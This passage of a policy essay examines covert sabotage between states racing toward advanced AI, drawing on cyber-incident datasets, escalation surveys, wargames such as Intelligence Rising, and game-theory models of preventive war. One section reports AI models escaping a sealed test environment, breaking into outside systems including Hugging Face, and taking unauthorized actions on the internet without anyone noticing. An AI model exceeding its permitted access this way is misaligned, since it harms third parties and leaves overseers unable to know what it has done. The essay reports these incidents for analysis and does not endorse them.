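China accuses the United States in turn. In December 2024 its national computer emergency team said American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from a materials research institute and a large technology company. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. Neither target was an AI laboratory. The closest case is DeepSeek, which limited new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media said the attacking computers were in the United States, but hackers routinely use computers in other countries, so the location does little to identify the attackers. The attacks disrupted DeepSeek's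 public service, and the company did not report any damage to its training.

Iran's bombing of Amazon datacenters in March 2026 is confirmed, but nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a particular AI model.

No public evidence shows that any state has sabotaged a rival's frontier training. It could have happened without becoming known, since fast16 went about two decades without a public explanation and an AI laboratory might blame its own code for years. Without a known case, every claim about how well such sabotage would work rests on analogy, war games and accidents. Espionage against the AI industry, however, is an established fact, and the companies have kept operating despite it.

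### When hacking becomes cheap

Much of the writing on MAIM predates the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, so a laboratory that takes a week to fix a flaw is no longer fast enough.

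For now, this probably favors attackers. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its own AI agents now worked throughout its systems. Its response included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Most teams met their security targets by early summer, which is quick for a company but still slow compared with 10 hours.

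Over time the advantage may shift to the laboratories, because they have the best models first. Anthropic uses its newest models to look for weaknesses in its own defenses before anyone else has access to those models. On AISI's figures, an attacker relying on downloadable models would be some months behind. A government with a weak AI industry would therefore lose its covert options just as it became most worried, unless it stole a strong model first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that this would leave it to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing. But AI can repair software much faster than it can replace a bribed engineer or a burned-out transformer, so some kinds of sabotage would still work.

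As AI makes hacking easier, attacks also become harder to attribute. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) said that AI had collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state operations and individuals. Investigators often infer that a government is responsible from the skill and effort behind an attack. If a lone criminal can match both, a laboratory that finds a sophisticated intruder has less basis for judging whether Beijing or Washington was responsible. The same trend threatens the convenient accident of level 3, because a laboratory that can stop only criminals may soon be unable to stop even them.

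### Accidents that look like attacks

In 2026 AI models also broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, which led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises run by an outside company, which had left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they may have still believed that their targets were simulated. In one case the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. In August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

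These models were recklessly pursuing narrow goals, not trying to sabotage anybody's AI, which makes the incidents hard to interpret from outside. If an American model broke into a Chinese laboratory during such a test, Chinese investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to a company that works with the US government, but they could not see that no person had chosen the target.

A denial might not help, because a company may not know what its models have done. According to thezvi, in 141,006 test runs Anthropic's models had internet access they should not have had, and the company noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back. If a foreign government had complained before then, Anthropic could have denied everything in good faith and been wrong. After a few such cases, a government that had ordered an attack could blame an escaped model, and its rival would have trouble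 disproving the story.

Some differences can help distinguish sabotage by a state from an accidental intrusion by an AI model. A model trying to score well on a test takes what it needs for the exercise and has no reason to return, whereas a state would return to the same laboratory and focus on its AI training. Companies have also disclosed the accidents, so foreign governments can compare them with an unexplained intrusion. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise governments to decide in advance how diplomats, police and the military would respond to attacks carried out by AI, and to rehearse the response. Including a false alarm in the rehearsal would be especially useful, because in a real one officials would have a few hours to decide whether an enemy had attacked or somebody else's experiment had gone wrong.

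## Whether covert attacks between states have led to war

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a proven act of sabotage against its leading AI project, though governments have often had to respond to other kinds of covert attack. No known cyberattack has started a war by itself, but two of the best-known covert rivalries, between Iran and its enemies and between Russia and Ukraine, ended in open war.

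### Two decades of recorded cyberattacks

The most detailed evidence comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues compile and which covers pairs of states that are active rivals. According to their *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (Modern War Institute), version 2.0 lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them and simple disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, another 28 percent. Only 10.7 percent are "degradation" attacks, which damage the target's systems. Severity scores run from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death. Few incidents score 5 or 6, and none scores higher.

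A Cato Institute paper by some of the same researchers examines how victims responded to 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, using an earlier version of the dataset. Only 89 of the operations, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses were usually about as severe as the original attack. The United States made 25 of the 35 stronger responses, answering repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Only 11 operations produced even a temporary political concession, and each time the attacker also used other tools, such as sanctions or military threats.

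These response rates cover only cyber responses, so a victim that replied with missiles or by expelling diplomats would count as not responding. Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual-defense clause after a destructive Iranian cyberattack in 2022, and then expelled Iran's diplomats. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The dataset would leave out that case because Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were already exchanging fire. The dataset also relies on public reports, so it misses attacks and retaliation that stayed secret. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which has a different scope, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, about eight times as many as this dataset.

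Even if none of the 433 incidents led to war, the risk could still be considerable. When something has never happened in a number of trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the number of trials, which here is about 0.7 percent per incident. If two AI rivals carried out ten such acts a year for five years, and each act independently carried that risk, the chance of war would be about 29 percent. For the 46 or so incidents that damaged systems, the upper limit is about 6.5 percent each, and fifty acts at that rate would make war almost certain. The true risk is probably far below these limits, but the record is too short to prove it.

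### Whether people answer hacking as they answer bombs

Governments may respond mildly to cyberattacks because most do little damage, or because people react less strongly to hacking than to bombing. To separate these explanations, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the attack caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*).

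Kreps and Schneider reported on the political science website Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands, 42 percent of respondents supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent for a conventional attack and 62 percent for a nuclear one. They suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine hackers killing thousands, or that hacking frightens people less because there is no explosion to see and the deaths come days later. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, find the gap harder to explain, because other research shows that people react similarly, in psychological terms, to cyber and conventional terrorism.

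The survey shows that the method of attack matters, but not that hacking is safe, since more than two in five respondents were willing to bomb the country responsible. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found similar results using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary many features of a scenario at once. Americans preferred to retaliate in kind but would go further as damage and deaths mounted. A sabotaged training run would kill nobody, so on this evidence few voters would demand air strikes in response. But leaders might care much more than voters if they thought the delay had lost them the AI race.

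Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made cadets more likely to escalate, which seems to contradict Kreps and Schneider. They told 735 cadets at West Point that an attack in Somalia had killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either physical or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an Iranian-sponsored group, or a group with no named sponsor. After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 percent after a physical attack.

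Kreps and Schneider asked whether people wanted air strikes, while Sukin and Hedgecock asked whether the response went beyond the original attack. A cyberattack ranks low on the escalation ladder, so answering it with physical force counts as escalation, while answering a physical attack the same way counts as proportional. Part of the difference also comes from the list of responses, which was the same for every cadet and so offered fewer ways to escalate after a physical attack. The list does not fully explain the results, because 54 percent escalated after a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, whereas random choices would have produced 43 percent.

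About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force, so the supposed barrier between cyberattacks and physical conflict does not always hold. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 percent supported a physical attack on Iran, but only 7 percent did so when the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored. An AI rival would not have the protection of a proxy if the victim traced the sabotage to its intelligence service. The cadets were also considering a country without nuclear weapons, and they would probably have been more cautious about China.

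### What players do in wargames

In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano drew on simulations and surveys and concluded that cyber operations offer an "offramp", a way for a government to respond to a crisis without using military force. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking can ease a crisis in some circumstances and worsen it in others.

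*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested one of the dangerous conditions in a game with 580 players. The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region. In the second, more serious crisis, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams had a secret way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system, the network that passes launch orders. Some learned that the neighbor could do the same to them.

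| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A way to hack the neighbor only | 41% | 21% |
| A way to hack the neighbor, and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness of its own only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made players cautious, although many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a government that feared losing control of its weapons might use them early. Some teams did let junior commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons, which raises the risk of an accident. The teams that could hack their neighbor were the aggressive ones. By the second crisis, more than 80 percent of them had used the tool, often together with air strikes on the neighbor's nuclear forces. Players trusted it even though the instructions said its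 effects might not last. About 30 percent of the teams without the tool included it in their plans anyway.

Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) had already argued that hacking usually supports other kinds of power and does little alone, but that attacks on nuclear command systems during a crisis undermine deterrence and make war more likely. A government that has hacked a system may lose access at any moment, so it is tempted to act while it still can.

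In the wargame, no live opponent responded to the teams' choices, and Schneider and colleagues made the hacking tool stronger than any that a state is likely to have. Each group had about 29 teams, so 21 percent is only around six teams. The result also concerns nuclear command systems, which a saboteur of AI laboratories would have no reason to target. Still, the wargame suggests that confidence in a covert weapon can encourage a government to use open force alongside it.

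Another game, Tantalus, tested whether threats can stop hacking. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games in which 1,090 players chose an action, received threats from the others, and could then change their minds. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks, but players made far fewer threats against cyberattacks, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable. This fits the mild responses in the incident data. If governments think the same way, a covert contest over AI could continue partly because nobody tries hard to stop it.

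Only one of these exercises dealt with attacks run by AI. *Red Kraken* describes a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held on 21 July 2026. Members of Congress from both parties played the United States during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China. The two sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo.

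The AI agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. As the Americans adjusted their defenses, it attacked the companies that run military logistics and then the data that their AI tools rely on. Finally, it corrupted the information used to make decisions, much as fast16 did. The agent aimed to delay American forces while Beijing moved against Taiwan, so in this game hacking was preparation for a military confrontation.

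Red Kraken does not test whether such attacks would start a war, because the American team could only defend itself. It was also a single game of three moves, and the agent's choices reflect the documents its designers trained it on.

### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. After Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, Iranian hackers spent more than a year flooding American banks' websites with traffic, and in 2016 the US Justice Department indicted seven Iranians over the attacks. In August 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The United States did not respond to the bank attacks or the Aramco attack with military force.

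Hacking seems to have helped the United States and Iran avoid a battle in June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump approved air strikes, called them off, and reportedly had the military instead hack Iranian computers that controlled missile launches. This is probably the best real example of the offramp that Jensen and Valeriano describe.

Sabotage of the nuclear program became more violent after that. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the father of Iran's nuclear weapons work. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel but did not fire missiles in return. Two days after the blackout, it announced that it would enrich uranium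 to 60 percent, having never before gone above 20. Nuclear weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites. Iran launched hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and during that fighting Iran hit the Amazon datacenters in the Gulf. In late April talks were close to collapse.

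Sabotage may have postponed the war by giving worried governments an alternative to bombing. American officials reportedly hoped that Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to launch air strikes. But Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, and the bombing came 15 years after the malware was exposed. The 2015 agreement, which removed about 98 percent of Iran's enriched uranium, did far more to reduce the danger.

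The argument that sabotage helped cause the war rests mainly on the April 2021 attack, which damaged the plant. Iran responded by enriching uranium closer to weapons grade, and the resulting stockpile became one of the main reasons for the bombing. Iran might have done this anyway, since it was already breaking the limits and wanted leverage in negotiations, but the timing suggests that the sabotage at least made it happen sooner. An AI company that lost several weeks to sabotage might similarly respond by cutting safety tests or starting a riskier project sooner.

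Other events explain the 2025 war better than sabotage does. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel was less willing to live with threats on its borders. It badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and its air strikes damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024. By then Israel and Iran had openly attacked each other twice. Attacking Iran's nuclear sites had become much less dangerous for Israel just as Iran's uranium stockpile made waiting look worse. Sabotage probably had a modest effect, first relieving some of the pressure to attack and later pushing Iran's nuclear program toward a point that Israel would not accept.

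The covert campaign still lasted about 20 years before the bombing, counting from 2005, when the attackers began preparing Stuxnet. In *AI 2027*, only 17 months pass between the theft and the treaty. But the saboteurs were far stronger than Iran, and they could keep open the option of bombing because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine were among the most damaging publicly known. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, causing damage the White House estimated at $10 billion. Western governments publicly blamed Russian military intelligence and responded with sanctions and indictments.

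Ukraine did not escalate in response to any of these attacks. Schneider cites a 2017 study of Ukraine by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov among the quantitative work that found no escalation in response to hacking. The case is hard to interpret, though, because the two countries were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, where more than 14,000 people died between 2014 and early 2022, and a blackout was a small provocation compared with daily shelling.

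Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it wanted political control over the country, which eight years of disguised troops, proxy forces and hacking had not achieved. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, its hackers disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian military used. This attack accompanied the invasion but did not cause it. Two weeks after the invasion, Healey (2022) warned in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* that cyber conflict between Russia and the West might escalate to war. He was worried about the effect of hacking in a severe international crisis, which years of hacking in calmer times had not tested.

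In both of these rivalries, the side that had carried out most of the sabotage started the open war. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's nuclear program before bombing it, and Russia hacked Ukraine before invading it. Most research on escalation examines how the victim will respond, and both surveys put respondents in the victim's position. The surveys and the incident data therefore support the claim that victims rarely go to war over a cyberattack, but they do not show that covert rivalries stay covert. A government can tolerate sabotage for years and still be attacked by a saboteur that is dissatisfied with the results.

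Iran's case fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about hardened AI projects fairly well, because years of sabotage had slowed its enrichment without stopping it. Russia's case fits less well, because Russia wanted to control Ukraine, while an AI saboteur would only want to stop a project.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have hacked each other for more than two decades without going to war, and have sometimes managed the problem by negotiation. The Obama administration answered Chinese theft of company secrets with covert retaliation and talks, which led to a 2015 agreement to limit commercial hacking.

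The Volt Typhoon intrusions come closest to sabotage. In 2023, American agencies disclosed that Chinese state hackers, codenamed Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure networks. In February 2024, they said the hackers had been inside some of those networks for at least five years. According to CSIS, the targets included communications, energy, transportation and water systems, and analysts judged the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies responsibility. The US government responded by warning companies, publishing technical details and disabling a network of hijacked routers the hackers had used.

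That response was restrained, considering that the intruders could have threatened the water supply, but they had not yet damaged anything. The case shows that Washington will tolerate preparations for sabotage, but it is weak evidence of how Washington would react to an attack that caused a blackout. It also shows how similar spying and preparing for an attack can look. The Cato paper warned in 2019 that if the United States hacked more aggressively, its rivals might treat every intrusion as the first stage of an attack. A Chinese agent who broke into an American AI laboratory to copy files would leave much the same traces as one planning to spoil a training run.

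The absence of war between the United States and China also has many possible causes. Both have nuclear weapons, they trade heavily with each other, and they have not recently fought over anything else. In both rivalries that ended in war, the attacker had nuclear weapons (Israel is widely believed to have them) and the target did not. Three cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons made the difference, but the pattern is consistent with Fearon's argument that such weapons make open war between great powers much less attractive. Iran and Ukraine are therefore imperfect guides to a US-China rivalry.

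### The attacks missing from the record

States probably choose attacks they expect to get away with. If so, the record consists largely of acts that were unlikely to start a war, and it can't show whether bolder attacks would have led to one. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the lack of escalation so far to the limited impact of cyberattacks and to how states have chosen to use them. Both could change. A state trying to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage would need an attack with a large impact, and it might care less about the risk of escalation.

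No recorded cyberattack has threatened the survival of a nuclear power. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, notes that nobody has seen cyber operations used during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It therefore advises policymakers not to rely too heavily on hacking as a way to defuse a crisis. Sabotage of a decisive AI project would have even less precedent, because the saboteur might believe its survival was at stake if the project succeeded, and the victim might believe the same if the project failed while the saboteur's own continued.

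North Korea offers a partial precedent. Under President Barack Obama, the United States tried to disrupt North Korean missile tests by hacking the systems that guided and controlled the launches. North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and its government regards them as the guarantee of its survival. According to the Cato paper, the operations neither stopped the missile program nor led to escalation. The journalist Bob Woodward recounts that when advisers proposed further cyber operations in 2017, Trump complained that they would get him into a war.

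This was an attack on a nuclear-armed state's most important weapons program, and no war followed, so sabotage with very high stakes can pass without open retaliation. But North Korea could build and test more missiles, and it was far too weak to want a war with the United States. China would be much better able to fight one, and in an AI race it might not have time to recover from sabotage.

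## Whether restraint holds as one side nears decisive AI

Few nuclear powers have believed that a rival was months away from a permanent advantage, so researchers have used mathematical models and exercises in which people play the governments involved to study how a state might behave in that position. They can use the models to calculate how effective sabotage would have to be to keep a frightened state from attacking openly. The exercises show what people choose when they face that decision.

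CNAS (2026) divides the competition for AGI into four phases. First both states are pursuing it, then one is on the verge of achieving it, then only one has it, and finally both do. Restraint is most in doubt in the two middle phases, when one state may expect to lose ground quickly. CNAS adds that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment.

### The arithmetic of a preventive war

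Suppose two states divide something valuable every year, such as influence over world affairs, and each year's total is worth 1. Each state values next year's stakes at 0.9 times this year's, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. Permanent control of everything is then worth 10, and a permanent half share is worth 5. A war settles the division permanently, and each side loses 1, once, by fighting it.

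One state is losing ground because its rival's AI is improving faster. The stakes are worth 10, and the state would lose 1 by fighting. If it fights now, it will win half the stakes, for a net gain of 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits a year, its rival will be so much stronger that it would win only 30%, for a net gain of 3 − 1 = 2.

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's stakes, worth 1. From next year on, it has no reason to give the declining state more than that state could win by fighting then, which is 2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, so it fights.

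Both states lose, because the war destroys 2 of the 10 they had to share. The rising state would promise to be generous later, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon set out the standard version in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". The same logic applies to any state that expects to decline, including one about to lose its monopoly on AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider that state the more likely attacker.

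Sabotage can change the decision by keeping the rising state from getting so far ahead.

| Share the declining state could win by fighting next year | Most that peace is worth to it now | What it does, if fighting now is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no sabotage) | 2.80 | Fights |
| 0.40 | 3.70 | Fights |
| About 0.43 | 4.00 | Could go either way |
| 0.45 | 4.15 | Holds back if the sabotage costs less than 0.15 |

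Sabotage that halved the expected loss would therefore not prevent the war. It would have to cancel about two-thirds of the loss, and it would have to be reliable. If success would keep the later share at 0.45 and failure would leave it at 0.3, the declining state holds back only if it believes the sabotage has at least an 89 percent chance of success, even when the sabotage is free. Few governments could be that confident. Analysts still disagree about how much Stuxnet achieved, even though they have inspectors' reports.

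Slowing the rival can also keep the peace, even if it eventually gets just as far ahead. Suppose the declining state's share falls by 0.05 a year for four years and ends at the same 0.3. Each year that state finds waiting slightly better than fighting, because the rising state can make up for a small loss with concessions now. With these numbers, peace survives if the fall takes at least three years. A rival on course to cause the whole fall in one year would have to be slowed by two-thirds. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, sabotage never slows DeepCent by more than 40 percent.

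The fall might be slow even without sabotage. Mazarr expects many gains from advanced AI to take years to become useful, since scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make the goods. He also thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for even a hugely intelligent AI to produce results in proportion to its intelligence. If he is right, the declining state may never lose enough in any one year to justify a war.

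Even when the decline is slow, the rising state must make concessions to keep the peace. If the share it could win by fighting falls by 0.05 a year, the declining state needs about 0.85 of the first year's stakes to stay at peace, although it could win only half by fighting. In an AI race, the concessions might mean sharing the technology or giving way over Taiwan. A leader that believes it is winning may refuse, as the American President does in the race ending of *AI 2027* when China asks for a pause.

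The example also assumes a low cost of war. One year's stakes might describe a limited exchange of strikes, but a nuclear war would cost far more. If war cost more than 4, the declining state would hold back even without sabotage. It would also have no threat left to bargain with, so it might lose everything peacefully. This reasoning underlies Fearon's more recent argument that nuclear weapons would keep an AGI race from ending in war.

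Suppose keeping the two sides level takes sabotage every year rather than a single successful operation. A one-time war cost of 1 for each state is equivalent to 0.1 a year forever, so avoiding war saves the two states 0.2 a year between them. Both can prefer endless sabotage to war as long as the sabotage, including the damage it does, costs them less than 0.2 a year in total. The sabotage also has to work every year, because one failure could bring back the original problem.

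### When better sabotage makes things worse

Peter Schram, one of the scholars who argued that gray-zone conflict is a sign of working deterrence, developed a formal theory of this use of limited force in his 2021 article "Hassling: How States Prevent a Preventive War". By "hassling" a rival to slow its rise, a state can avoid a war it would otherwise have started.

In his later article "When Capabilities Backfire" (2022), however, Schram finds that a state can end up worse off after improving its means of low-level conflict. The worked example can show how this happens if it begins with the rising state deciding whether to start its AI project.

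If the rising state never starts the project, the two sides stay level and each has 5. If it starts and the declining state has no means of sabotage, the declining state goes to war, which leaves the rising state with 4. The rising state therefore does better not to start. If the declining state can use sabotage to hold its later share at 0.45, however, it prefers sabotage to war. The rising state expects this, so it starts the project and ends up with nearly 6, while the declining state gets at most 4.15. The ability to sabotage leaves the declining state at least 0.85 worse off, because its rival no longer fears a war.

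This is awkward for MAIM, whose escalation ladder is supposed to let a state begin with mild measures. A rival that expects a spoiled training run instead of a missile strike may decide that the project is worth the risk. But this objection holds only if the threat of a missile strike was credible, and Mazarr thinks it never was, at least between the United States and China. If he is right, a state loses no deterrence by getting better at covert sabotage, because the threat it replaces was already empty.

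### Sabotage as the outcome of a single round

Root models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. But the game has only one round, so it can't show whether a covert contest would last or collapse over time. Real governments choose repeatedly, with new information about how close their rivals are to decisive AI.

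Root's analysis starts from mutual sabotage in a single-round game, then extends the game to make it more realistic. One extension includes "wonder weapons", destabilizing arms that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Others let the countries play repeatedly or strike preemptively. Each extension strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

The result for repetition is surprising because game theorists usually expect repeated play to help rivals cooperate, since each can punish the other later for cheating now. That threat works only if the rivals care enough about what they could lose later. A state that expects the first AGI to settle the rivalry has much less to fear from punishment afterward.

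Root's final extension adds dangers shared by both countries that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that escapes its makers' control. These could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Fear of these dangers might drive one state to sabotage another's project, but it could also give both states a reason to stop.

### When holding back is rational

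Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when such shared dangers are large enough to matter. In their RAND model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. Exactly one gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both incur a shared loss *c* from the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

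Acceleration pays, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If the prize *A* is 100, the consolation *B* is 40 and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The decision to accelerate then depends on whether the loss from the shared danger is more or less than 12.

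| One country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, when the danger costs 5 | 70 | 53 |
| Accelerate, when the danger costs 5 | 77 | 65 |
| Hold back, when the danger costs 20 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate, when the danger costs 20 | 62 | 50 |

When the danger is valued at 5, both countries accelerate and get 65, although they could have had 70. When it is valued at 20, a country does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Two governments that fear the danger can therefore still end up racing because neither trusts the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint needs both a shared view of the danger and some way to check what the other side is doing.

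Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, that conclusion requires a shared danger that outweighs the gain from winning. Governments that disagree about the size of the danger could each follow the logic correctly and reach opposite decisions. Abraham and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that both countries have the same beliefs.

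A second version of their model has many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which may be higher on the normal path or on the accelerated one. These returns matter less when AGI is more likely to arrive in each round. With the numbers above and a danger that lowers the payoff by 5, a 10 percent chance per round means that restraint holds if the normal path earns about 0.8 more per round than accelerating. The normal path has to earn 7 more at a 50 percent chance and 28 more at 80 percent.

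If the danger carries a loss of 20, a higher chance of AGI arriving strengthens restraint instead. At a 10 percent chance, a country resists accelerating if doing so would gain it no more than about 0.9 extra per round. At 50 percent, it resists gains of up to 8. The approach of AGI therefore does not always weaken restraint. It makes ordinary business matter less, and makes the hope of winning or the fear of disaster, whichever is greater, matter more. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival constant within each game and leave a rising chance to future work, so these figures compare separate games, not stages of a single race.

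Their model does not include sabotage as a choice, but its effect is easy to add. Suppose saboteurs slow any country that accelerates, so that the slower country's chance of finishing first rises from 30 to 45 percent. The gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 3. A loss of 5 from the danger is then enough to make mutual restraint possible, though it was not enough before. This is a simplified version of the case for MAIM, and it works only if the saboteurs can tell who is accelerating and leave everyone else alone. In Root's single round, each country sabotages the other regardless of what the other has done.

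### Attacks by the runner-up in Intelligence Rising

Live exercises drop the assumption that states calculate. The most heavily used AI race game with a published study is Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

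Players divide into four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Every turn, each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and may keep either secret. A facilitator then determines what happens, partly by rolling dice. Teams also have scores for military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that covert acts were routine in their games. Teams, especially governments, made broad use of their cyber capabilities to steal or sabotage research, and teams also bribed rivals' employees. In most games, players publicly condemned underhanded behavior while secretly engaging in it. The study does not report how many of these acts took place, or how many were sabotage rather than theft.

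For most of a typical game, this hostility stayed below open war. Military force seldom played a major role before the final stage, and when it did, the cause was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade. In the final stage of quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Some of these attacks were cyber operations to halt or steal the leader's project, so not all of them amounted to war. But players also sent troops and autonomous weapons into battle, and in a few games they launched nuclear weapons.

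One cause of the late crises was that, surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in hacking. The better hackers could then steal the leader's work in the last turn, which upset the race at the worst moment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that a buildup of cyber strength could be more destabilizing than a military buildup. They suggest this may be because teams inevitably built up armies in public but could build up hacking tools in secret. Governments that rely on covert weapons to avoid war may therefore alarm each other more than they would by building tanks.

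Agreements did little to help. Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Teams often negotiated in the closing minutes, and some of these hasty deals collapsed into cyber or military conflict before the session ended.

This is the best available support for the fear that restraint fails as one side nears decisive AI, but the game's design may account for part of the result. The session has a last turn, and players who know it is coming have no future to protect. Game theorists expect cooperation to collapse in that situation. The rules also let a team win by reaching the most advanced AI or by accumulating power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum. Players who order a missile strike also don't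 suffer its consequences, and in the preventive-war example, a state that loses nothing by going to war is the one most tempted to fight.

The 43 games are also not fully independent evidence, because the same three facilitators refereed them all and had helped design the game and write the study. They filled in a written record after only 17 of the games and otherwise relied partly on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Many players came from groups already worried about AI. None of the 35 in-person games took place in China, so the play mostly reflected Western ideas of how the Chinese government would act.

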